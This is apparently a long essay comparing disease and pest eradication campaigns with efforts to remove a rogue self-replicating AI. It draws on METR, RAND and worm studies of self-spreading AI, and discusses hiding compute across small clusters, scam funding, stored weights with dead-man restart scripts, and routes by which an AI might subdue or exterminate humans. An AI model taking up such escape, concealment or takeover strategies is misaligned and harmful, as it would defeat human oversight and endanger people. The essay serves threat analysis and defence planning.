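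Learning also failed to protect sperm whales in the long run. The whales adapted within a few years to whalers who used rowing boats and hand-thrown harpoons, but they had no defence when whalers eventually switched to explosive harpoons and powered ships that could outrun a whale. Whalers killed roughly three quarters of a million sperm whales in the twentieth century.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

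Notes that small models left for later copies in Anthropic's tests suggest that an AI replicator could pass on what it had learned more easily than a whale could. It might also work out a new method before an old one failed. The best experimental evidence comes from the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The researchers tested it on a network like a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. They gave each machine at least one security weakness and used an open-weight model from 2025 to drive the worm.

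They repeated the experiment 15 times and let the worm run for seven days each time. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploited a flaw in Windows, and computers with Microsoft's patch for it were safe from that attack. The AI worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit what it found, so patching any one flaw would have protected only the machines that had no other. The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

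Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control succeeded, mostly because the attack code it wrote contained mistakes. Repeated attempts made up for much of this. If every attempt on a machine had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of five 94%. In fact the worm took control of 70% of the machines in a week, which suggests that some were consistently harder than others.

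It also spread far more slowly than SQL Slammer. Each machine required hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network.

The experiment was a limited test of planning. The worm planned attacks, but it never had to anticipate a defender, because the network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion detection. Every machine could also reach every other. In the main experiment, the copies did not have to set up the model themselves, because it ran on a shared pool of processors. When the researchers tested that step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

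People still provide the best examples of planning against defenders. Before losing any machines, the SolarWinds attackers made their code lie dormant. An AI could make similar preparations, partly because governments and companies publish much of their advice on responding to attacks. Human targets can also plan and choose when to fight.

### One remedy for every copy

Exact copying gives defenders an advantage they lack against mosquitoes. Copies of a model's weights are normally identical, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in all of them. In May 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, and copies of the worm that got a reply stopped spreading. Ireland's potato crop was vulnerable for the same reason in 1845, when blight destroyed it, because it consisted largely of clones of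 one variety.

Selection also cannot act on identical copies. If every copy is equally easy to detect, removing 90% leaves the other 10% just as easy to detect. Selection could still act on differences in the copies' notes, tools or surrounding code. A replicator could also switch to a different model, and in Palisade's tests Claude and GPT models already copied Qwen's weights instead of their own.

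The adaptive worm supports both sides of this argument. All its copies used the same model and left similar traces, such as reusing passwords from one machine on another, which would have given defenders something to search for. But the researchers had deliberately given it no way to hide. The worm could also modify its own code, so a remedy that depended on particular traces might soon stop working. A remedy that exploited a weakness in the model's weights would probably last longer, but defenders would need a way to deliver it to copies they had not found.

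A model would have to retrain itself to remove a weakness in its weights, and it might then lose the goals it was trying to protect. Developers can't yet reliably predict how training will change a model's behaviour, and a rogue model working in secret would probably find it no easier. A model therefore has a serious reason to leave its weights alone, but it can still improve its notes and tools. The worm's researchers did not retrain its model, so they attribute much of the worm's success to the software around the model, which supplied relevant information and divided the work into steps.

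Biologists disagree with Boudry about how far AI could evolve on its own. Boudry argues that companies and users currently breed AI systems as people breed dogs, choosing which versions survive. He thinks AI would develop a desire for dominance only if someone programmed it in or if thousands of generations of blind selection produced it. At one generation every three days, even a thousand generations would take more than eight years.

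In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its summary of their original paper, adds that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. If so, counting generations underestimates how fast it could change. But Müller and colleagues mostly support their warning with laboratory tests of self-replication, which don't show that any system would persist outside the laboratory.

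This dispute matters less for a removal campaign, because both sides accept that removal would favour the versions best at evading it, whether or not those versions sought power.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can also use AI to adapt. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" to fight hostile ones. The researchers who built the adaptive worm propose using the same kind of AI to find weaknesses in a network before an attacker does, and to automate patch testing.

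Clark's suggestion has a discouraging precedent. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was meant to protect, including Air Canada's check-in system. A well-designed AI agent might do less damage, but companies and governments would still have good reason to keep strangers' software off their machines.

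The creators' proposal avoids this problem because owners would run the AI on their own networks. The AI could find and test a remedy much faster than people do now. But owners would still have to install it, and a legitimate defender usually can't ignore their objections as an attacker can. A hospital, for example, may be unable to restart a machine that is keeping someone alive. WannaCry struck about two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

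### How quickly each side can change

To adapt deliberately, each side has to notice a change, decide how to respond, and then act. The times below are rough estimates for a capable AI replicator and the institutions trying to remove it.

| Step | AI replicator | Human institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Seconds for a failed attack, much longer for the loss of distant copies | Minutes with good monitoring, months without it |
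| Decide | Minutes to hours | Hours for a prepared team, years for a divided organisation |
| Change | Minutes for notes or code, hours or more for retraining | Minutes to block an address, months to patch machines with many owners |

The AI has the advantage at most steps, but its copies can't all adapt at that speed. A copy that discovers a new defence has to tell the others, which may expose them, or leave them to discover it. Human institutions can share information openly, though OpenAI's teams were slow to do so before the Hugging Face attack. AI monitoring could shorten that kind of delay considerably, but it would do less to shorten the months that owners take to install a patch.

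People can act much faster when one organisation controls the remedy. Hutchins registered WannaCry's address within hours of the outbreak, without needing anything from the owners of infected machines. The advantage was temporary, because versions of the worm without that weakness appeared within days.

People can also adapt quickly when they are the ones under attack. In 2024 the defence analyst Daniel Patt told the US Congress that American Excalibur guided shells had initially hit their targets in Ukraine about 70% of the time, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Unlike the malaria campaign's local staff, armies already at war have both strong reasons to watch for a new weapon and permission to respond.

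Even urgent human responses can take months if they require physical production or testing. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that attacked people with physical weapons would also face delays. It might redesign a drone in an afternoon, but it would still have to build the new version and get it to the battlefield.

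## Stored copies, refuges and shared infrastructure

Even a campaign that adapts quickly can't remove a disease or pest from places it can't reach. In several campaigns, a disease or pest was nearly eliminated or declared gone, then returned from a reservoir that nobody was treating.

### Guinea worm in dogs

People usually catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, often on a leg or foot. Many sufferers bathe the blister in a pond to soothe the burning, and the worm releases its larvae into the water. No vaccine or medicine exists, so health workers filter and treat water and try to keep patients out of it. According to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026), human cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in 1986 to ten in 2025.

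Guinea worm also infects animals, so those ten human cases understate how much of it is left. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues describe in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* how infected dogs have complicated the campaign since 2012. The dogs carry the same species of worm as people and contaminate the same ponds. The Carter Center (2026) counted 684 animal infections in 2025, up from 664 the year before.

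Nearly two thirds of the 2025 total came from Cameroon. The World Health Organization (WHO) had certified the country free of Guinea worm in 2007, after it had reported no cases since 1997, but infected dogs then brought the worm back from Chad. Cameroon detected it in 2019 but responded slowly, and in 2025 it had 445 infected animals. It had no human cases that year, so counting only patients would have missed the outbreak. The WHO declared the country endemic again in April 2026, according to The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026).

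Health workers can shrink a reservoir once they know about it. Cameroon found 88 animals infected with Guinea worm in the first four months of 2026, against 250 in the same months of 2025, after most owners in the affected villages had agreed to tie up their dogs. But infections can rise again. In the Chadian province of Moyen-Chari, animal infections fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, and Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reports 32 so far in 2026. Tethering dogs also does nothing about wild hosts. Baboons seem to be sustaining transmission in Ethiopia, and researchers in South Sudan have started trapping small wild carnivores to test them and track them with GPS collars.

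### The return of the screwworm

A pest can also come back from land that the campaign never cleared. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. The United States got rid of it in 1966 by releasing huge numbers of sterile males (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). Females usually mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and later maintained a barrier of sterile flies in eastern Panama. Because South America still had screwworms, this was elimination in Dowdle's terms, although officials called it eradication.

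In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak, and the fly spread north through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026 those countries had reported more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human ones. USDA APHIS announced the first US case of the outbreak, in a three-week-old Texas calf, on 3 June 2026 (*USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*). By 6 November the US had 116 cases, nearly 55% more than eight days earlier. Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, gives 128 by 12 November. Scott (2026), in *More New World screwworm cases are detected*, reports cases and livestock movement restrictions across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

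*New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that the response has run short of sterile flies. The shortage is partly a result of earlier success. A factory in southern Mexico that could produce about 500 million sterile flies a week closed in 2012, when the region no longer had any screwworms. That left a plant in Panama with roughly a fifth of the capacity. Closing the factory saved money every year until 2023, and governments would face similar pressure to disband a team that had spent ten years looking for a rogue AI without finding one.

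### Seeds in soil and smallpox in freezers

Unlike dogs and flies, which have to eat and reproduce, some seeds can lie dormant for more than a century. The American botanist William Beal buried twenty bottles of seeds in 1879, and when researchers dug one up in 2021, some of the seeds still germinated.

Dormancy limits how fast a campaign can finish. If half the seeds in a field die or sprout each year, and farmers kill every plant before it produces more, a million seeds take 20 years to fall to about one, and more work on the visible plants can't shorten that.

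The US campaign against witchweed, a parasite of maize that farmers found in the Carolinas in the 1950s, partly solved this problem. Witchweed seeds lie dormant in the soil until chemicals from a host's roots make them sprout. Officials injected ethylene gas to make the seeds sprout with no host nearby, so the seedlings starved. This and other methods cleared more than 99% of the infested land, but the campaign was still going after sixty years.

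The smallpox virus survives only in laboratories, as far as anyone knows. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A year later Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the virus and died. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now hold the virus with the WHO's approval. But in 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow.

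The WHO's member states once planned to destroy the official smallpox stocks by the end of 1993, but have put it off ever since. Destroying them would no longer rule out the virus's return, because someone might rebuild it from its published genetic sequence. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had built horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000, using DNA ordered by post.

### Weights on a disk

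A stored AI model is more like that published sequence than like an infected dog. It is information, so it needs no food, and an unplugged drive draws no power and sends no network traffic. The 54-gigabyte model from earlier sections fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and even a model with 5 trillion parameters would fit on a portable hard drive.

Rebuilding smallpox from its sequence would take a specialised laboratory and months of skilled work, whereas anyone with suitable processors can start a stored model in minutes. No biological reservoir allows a disease or pest to be both stored so cheaply and brought back so quickly.

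A developer also cannot recall weights once they are public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies stayed in circulation. Developers of open-weight models invite the public to take copies. Alibaba's Qwen models, which Palisade's agents copied from machine to machine, have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, though automated systems probably account for many of those downloads. A government could order websites to stop offering a model, but it could not search every drive, and most of the people holding a copy would have done nothing wrong.

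Stored copies disappear as drives fail and people delete old files, but this can take decades. If 10,000 copies were left after a campaign and owners lost or erased 10% of them each year, it would take about 87 years to get down to the last copy, assuming nobody made new ones.

How much stored copies matter depends on what made the AI rogue. If people built it from an ordinary open-weight model plus instructions, tools and notes, a clean copy of the model on somebody's laptop is only the largest component of the rogue AI. Removing the instructions, tools and notes might be worthwhile, although whoever assembled them could do so again. If training put the harmful goals into the weights, every copy of the weights would preserve them.

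### What could start a stored copy

Stored weights do nothing until someone or something runs them, which is the best reason to think that this reservoir is manageable. A person might run them out of malice or curiosity, or without knowing what the file contained. A surviving copy of the AI might also run them, or the AI might leave a small script on a neglected machine that would start the stored model if messages from other copies stopped.

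Such a script would need a machine that was switched on, but it would use almost no processing power, so it would not produce the signs that reveal a running model. Once the script started the model, the model would need enough processors to run and would be as visible as any other copy. Defenders who discovered the trigger could also set it off themselves when they were ready, much as ethylene makes witchweed sprout at the wrong moment.

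If each of 10,000 stored copies had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of restarting each year, defenders should expect ten restarts a year. Each would begin with a single copy, which good monitoring might catch before it spread. But defenders could never stop monitoring, so the campaign would have achieved elimination at best, rather than eradication.

A forgotten vial of smallpox is more dangerous now than it was in the 1980s, because countries had stopped vaccinating the public by then and most people alive today have no protection. A stored AI, on balance, probably becomes less dangerous with age, provided that defenders keep improving. It does not learn while it is stored, so if someone started it after five years, it would face newer defences, probably including more capable AI and tools designed to find that particular model. However, more machines would be powerful enough to run it,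 and the people who had fought it the first time might have moved on to other work.

### Clusters that nobody can find

A campaign might not even reach the stored copies. In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a research group that tests AI models, argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that rogue agents could earn money from online scams, use it to obtain processors through shell companies or other routes, and spread their copies across many hidden computing clusters. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, they concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut these clusters down.

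A rogue AI could plausibly get enough money through fraud to rent its own computing power. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023. An AI that took a twentieth of that would have $145 million a year, enough to rent about 8,000 H100 processors continuously at $2 an hour each.

Hiding that many processors is harder. They would draw nearly 6 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. If the AI owned the machines and split them into a thousand groups of eight, each group would draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars. But eight of these processors have only 640 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter they could not hold a model much above 600 billion parameters. Splitting a larger model between distant sites would slow it down a lot. An AI could therefore use small hidden sites or run the largest models at full speed,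 but it would struggle to do both. Cheaper and better processors will weaken this constraint.

Buying or renting processors is probably also easier to police than the scams that pay for them, since there are few large sellers of processors and many potential scam victims. But secret human projects often come to light because an employee talks, and a rogue AI might have no employees.

METR itself gave the threat a lower priority. It decided not to set a separate evaluation threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations, which an AI would need for rogue replication and for much else. This decision was about what to measure, and METR did not retract the argument about hidden clusters.

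According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR has since examined AI agents inside the large AI companies. It concluded that by early 2026 the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that the deployment would probably fail once people actively investigated it. This is consistent with the 2024 argument, because a company that suspects a rogue deployment on its own servers can inspect them or turn them off, but nobody can do that to a cluster they have not found.

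### RAND's three options

If people cannot find the copies, they could attack the infrastructure that all the copies need. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it imminently threatens humanity and the US government. The study considers only methods that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so it leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, deterring the AI and bargaining with it.

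The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, each sending out an electromagnetic pulse that induces voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But one explosion produces a field close to this strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover. Covering all of it would take 1,500, which is not far short of the number of warheads the United States has deployed.

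Vermeer lists four assumptions behind this option:

- The pulses would damage enough electronics.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
- The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's efforts to survive.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake the explosions for an attack and respond in kind.

The first assumption is very uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and many data centres have similar shielding. Only setting off a bomb could settle the question. The pulses would also work poorly against stored copies. Long cables pick up the most energy, so an unplugged drive in a metal cabinet would be among the things most likely to survive.

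The fourth assumption would require the United States to explain itself convincingly to other governments within hours. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential* cyberattack exercise found that they needed to identify the attacker.

The second option is to shut down the internet, with the aim of stopping the AI from copying itself further and keeping its copies from coordinating. One method is to withdraw the announcements that networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest operators did this all at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Another is to attack the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses. The last is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet.

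| Method | What the US would need to control | What could still carry the AI's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the main routes | Nearly all of the largest operators, most of them probably based abroad | Smaller operators and private networks |
| Shut down the directory | 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the US | Saved copies of the directory, or numeric addresses |
| Disconnect cables and exchanges | More than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 undersea cables, some of them still planned | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

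The internet's directory of names is probably the easiest target, but Vermeer calls it "a solution to a human problem", since an AI could store the numeric addresses instead. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The remaining links would be slow, making it hard to move large files of model weights, but they might be good enough for short messages between copies of the AI.

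A country can disconnect itself from the internet much more easily than it can shut down the internet worldwide. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to withdraw their routes, and most of the country went offline almost at once and stayed off for five days. A worldwide shutdown would need many governments to do this together, whereas Vermeer's study deliberately looks at what one government can do alone. Any shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

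The third option is to release other AI, of which Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. The hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only what it had stolen. But a hunter under tight human control may be too restricted to win, and one with enough freedom to win may become a second rogue AI. A kill switch for the vermin would also be a risk, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

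Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with the hunter, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulses as a last resort. The hunter has to come before the shutdown because it needs the internet to reach its targets. Vermeer finds tool AI more promising than the alternatives, though highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. Vermeer therefore recommends planning with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such an AI from appearing.

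That conclusion depends heavily on studying only what one government could do alone, worldwide and in a hurry. It does not show that a slower campaign by many countries would fail. Vermeer expects local measures to work better wherever people can identify the targets, so the copies would still have to be found.

### A habitat that both sides need

All three options would damage systems that people depend on, because hospitals, banks, water companies and power stations use the same networks the AI would use. The people trying to remove the AI would use those networks too. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The outage also disabled the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so some had to travel to the data centres, and the service was down for about six hours.

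Island managers deal with a similar problem when they spread poison where other animals live. Before poisoning the rats on Australia's Lord Howe Island in 2019, they caught more than 200 woodhens, rare flightless birds that would have eaten the bait, and kept them in pens until it was safe to release them. Governments could likewise give hospitals, power companies and emergency services a separate network before a crisis. This would be expensive, and the AI might already be on some of the machines moved to the new network.

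An AI trying to subdue humanity would have to protect infrastructure too, because people supply its electricity, chips and repairs. Electricity would be the most urgent need. Many power stations depend on regular fuel deliveries, and backup generators at data centres typically have fuel for a few days at most.

Hardware would wear out much more slowly. In 2024 Meta reported that its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 processors had been unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about half the time because a processor or its memory was faulty. If each of those faults had permanently disabled one processor, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its processors a year and half of them in about seven years. Replacing them would require one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies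 on thousands of suppliers.

An AI that killed most people while it still needed them would therefore destroy its own means of survival. This dependence protects people from extermination better than from being subdued, because workers can keep infrastructure running under orders. When Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, they kept its Ukrainian staff at work. Such workers have some bargaining power, since they can strike or sabotage equipment, but they depend on the electricity too.

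The protection would end once machines could run the power stations, make the chips and repair one another. Vermeer's scenario assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintainers, which is the hardest case for defenders. Cutting the power to data centres would be much more effective against an AI that still needed human maintainers. People could restart the power stations later, but the AI would have to persuade or force someone to do it.

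### People in hiding

Human survivors could retreat to mountains, forests or bunkers, but staying there would take more resources than keeping a file on a disk. A thousand people need about 225 tonnes of grain a year and at least 3,000 litres of drinking water a day. Any fields they planted would be visible from the air, and survivors who relied on stored food would have to leave when it ran out.

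People in refuges have nevertheless held out against much stronger enemies. In Jamaica, people who had escaped from slavery, known as Maroons, farmed and fought in the mountains for decades until the British signed treaties with them in 1739 and 1740. The steep, forested ground protected them well from soldiers on foot, but it would protect people less well from drones with thermal cameras.

Humans also have no dormant form that could survive until a campaign ends. The nearest thing is a frozen embryo. In 2025 an American couple had a son from an embryo frozen in 1994. But frozen embryos need regular supplies of liquid nitrogen, and later a woman to carry the pregnancy, so they depend on other people surviving.

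Written knowledge can survive without anyone looking after it, and a small group with a good library could recover far more than its members remembered. But books and records contain only what somebody thought to write down. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. Most of the experts had retired, the records were poor, and the material did not come out right when engineers recreated the old process. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in the ingredients, which the first producers had not realized. A model's weights have no such gap, because an intact copy can do whatever the original could once it has the hardware and software to run.

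## Humans as the target

People are badly equipped to survive a removal campaign compared with a model's weights. They can't copy themselves or survive in storage, and each one takes nearly two decades to raise. On biology alone, humans would probably seem a much easier target than rogue AI.

### The case for human vulnerability

Births could not make up for heavy losses, since even the Hutterites, known for their very high birth rate, grew by only about 4% a year. People are also large, and a resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, which a thermal camera can detect at night. People can survive for weeks without food but only about three days without water.

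Most people get food and water through systems they neither control nor know how to repair. In February 2021, cold weather shut down power stations across Texas, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity. Water pumps then failed and pipes burst. The state counted 246 deaths, and the grid operator said the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks. An attacker could try to cause such failures everywhere at once. RAND ran an exercise in which players responded to uncontrolled AI agents that had control of water and power systems, robots and drones. The players put stronger infrastructure among their top priorities.

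This is a good case that an AI could kill a great many people, but a weaker case that it could subdue the survivors, because people who lose their electricity don't necessarily stop fighting. By late November 2022 Russian strikes had disabled nearly half of Ukraine's energy system, but Ukraine fought on. It had help, however, including generators and later electricity from its European neighbours. If an attack struck every country at once, no country would have neighbours with power to spare.

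### Recruits instead of births

To subdue people, an attacker has to reduce the number of active resisters, which grows when adults join. In a country of a million people with a birth rate of 2%, 20,000 babies are born each year, but none of them can fight until they are about fifteen. If 1% of the people already alive join a resistance movement, it gains 10,000 members at once.

Let *R* be the number of resisters and *h* the share of them that the attacker removes each month. Suppose *a* people join each month for reasons unconnected with those removals, and each removal prompts another *c* people to join, such as the victim's brothers or friends. Then recruits minus losses give

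d*R*/d*t* = *a* + *chR* − *hR* = *a* − (1 − *c*)*hR*

If *c* is above 1, each removal brings in more than one recruit, so attacks increase the number of resisters. The table shows how many resisters there are after a year, starting from 1,000, if nobody joins for other reasons (*a* = 0).

| Recruits per removal (*c*) | Attacker removes 10% a month | Attacker removes 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 69 |
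| 0.8 | 785 | 613 |
| 1.2 | 1,268 | 1,601 |

In the bottom row, an attacker ends up with more enemies if it doubles its effort. This doesn't happen with rats or viruses, because attacking them does not turn bystanders into new targets.

Even when *c* is below 1, the movement does not disappear while people keep joining for other reasons. Its size settles at *a* ÷ ((1 − *c*)*h*). With 20 such recruits a month (*a*), a *c* of 0.8 and a monthly removal rate (*h*) of 10%, it settles at 1,000 people.

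Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, spoke of "insurgent math", in which every innocent person his troops killed created ten new enemies. Research supports the idea that killing civilians strengthens an insurgency in some wars but not in others. In a 2010 study, Luke Condra and colleagues estimated that when foreign troops in Afghanistan killed two civilians, the average for such incidents, about six extra attacks followed in a district of average size over the next six weeks. They found no similar lasting effect in Iraq. In Chechnya, Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that it had not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, which suggests that fear can deter more people than anger recruits.

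Much depends on whether staying out of the fight keeps people safe. People lose little by joining the resistance if the attacker will kill them whatever they do. An AI with good surveillance could try to strike only active resisters, or make its killings look like accidents, and either would lower *c*. But it is hard to tell who is willing to resist, so the AI would sometimes kill people who would not have resisted, which would raise *c*.

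### The crossover point in Vietnam

The United States tried to win the Vietnam War with this arithmetic. The historian Edwin Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that American commanders could not launch large ground invasions of the North, so they relied on attrition in the South. They reasoned that Communist forces would shrink and eventually give up if they lost soldiers faster than they could replace them. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". This threshold is Bomford and O'Brien's first condition applied to an army. General Dave Palmer, quoted in Martin's *Crossover Points* (2017), later compared the strategy to trying to kill a tree by "plucking leaves faster than new ones could sprout".

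On 27 April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that "last month we reached the crossover point" everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces, according to *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Westmoreland wanted more troops, and thought the war could last five more years with the 470,000 already planned, three with 565,000 and two with 665,000. Johnson asked whether the enemy could add divisions too, and "If so, where does it all end?"

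The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, under Alain Enthoven, studied much the same question. American intelligence estimated that the Communists could replace 3,265 losses a week indefinitely. The office projected weekly Communist losses for three sizes of American force, at both the unusually high rate of early 1967 and the average rate for 1966.

| American troops by mid-1968 | Weekly losses at the early 1967 rate | Weekly losses at the 1966 rate |
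|---|---|---|
| 483,000 (already approved) | 3,188 | 2,121 |
| 559,000 (Westmoreland's minimum request) | 3,404 | 2,265 |
| 676,000 (his full request) | 3,696 | 2,460 |

Westmoreland's claim had some basis, since at the early 1967 rate enemy losses nearly matched replacements. But even with all the troops he requested, losses would have exceeded the limit by only 431 a week. Eliminating a force that he put at 285,000 would then have taken more than ten years. At the 1966 rate, losses would not have come close to the limit at any of the three troop levels.

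The table also assumes that enemy losses rise in proportion to American troops, but during 1966 American forces grew by 23% and enemy losses by only 13%.

To find out why, the office studied detailed accounts of 56 firefights from that year. In 47 of them the enemy had knowingly chosen to stand and fight, usually by ambushing or assaulting American troops. Only five began with Americans ambushing a moving enemy unit. Fifty-six is a small sample, but a study of other battles found that the enemy had started 88% of them. Enthoven's staff concluded that the Communists could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the United States sent. They could keep that up indefinitely and wait for American voters to tire of the war.

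In Vietnam, the side under attack largely set its own removal rate, because *h* depended on how often it chose to fight. A virus can't choose to infect nobody for six months while vaccinators run out of money. An AI replicator that planned could also stay quiet, so this advantage separates people from pathogens more than from a capable AI.

In July Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved a ceiling of 525,000 troops, below even Westmoreland's minimum request. Westmoreland remained optimistic in public, telling reporters in Washington on 21 November that Viet Cong units "can no longer fill their ranks from the South", in a speech that Moïse quotes elsewhere. He was "absolutely certain" that the enemy was losing, according to *Tet Offensive*, a history of the battle that followed.

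His command did not know how many enemies it had. As Moïse describes, its figure for guerrillas and militia rose to 112,760 in May 1966 and then stayed exactly the same until October 1967. Analysts who found that the true number was much higher came under pressure to keep the total down. In October the command dropped the militias and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852 even though the estimates for some of the remaining groups had risen. By July 1968 it had revised its late January count of soldiers in North Vietnamese units in the South from 55,744 to 93,501. A command with such unreliable counts can't tell whether it has reached a crossover point.

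The Tet Offensive began at the end of that January, when Communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. This time they chose to expose themselves, and an estimated 30,000 of them died. But the attrition strategy lost whatever credibility it still had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War*. American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later.

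### What Vietnam can and can't tell us about an AI

The Communists' losses were high by any ordinary standard. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, cites an official American estimate of 950,765 Communist battle deaths between 1965 and 1974. He thinks that is probably much too high, though General Vo Nguyen Giap agreed in 1969 that half a million had already died. Mueller found that hardly any country in the previous 150 years had accepted such military losses, in proportion to its population, in an international war.

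He therefore calls the American mistake reasonable. Guerrillas in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya had given up after suffering much less. Vietnam shows how much an organised population can endure, but most populations would probably give up sooner.

Births also mattered more in Vietnam than the simple recruitment equation suggests. Losses of 3,265 people a week come to about 170,000 a year, and roughly 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year. In a war that lasts decades, the number of children born eighteen years earlier limits the losses a resistance movement can sustain.

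An AI would also lack two of the American weaknesses that helped Hanoi. The United States mostly kept its ground troops out of North Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, so Communist units could retreat there to rest and rebuild. An AI attacking the whole world would have no reason to respect borders. Hanoi was also waiting for American public opinion to end the war, but an AI would have no voters who could turn against the war. People who hid to limit their losses might only delay defeat, unless the delay gave them time to build better defences or cut off the AI's power.

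### RAND's search for a route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could succeed. It leaves aside whether an AI would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans were "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". The team then tried to disprove this by examining three possible routes to extinction: nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering.

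According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but they could not rule out extinction through pathogens. They considered geoengineering a true extinction threat, and so a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but were unsure what AI would add to it.

There are more than eight billion people, so a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. To reduce the survivors to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.5% of them too.

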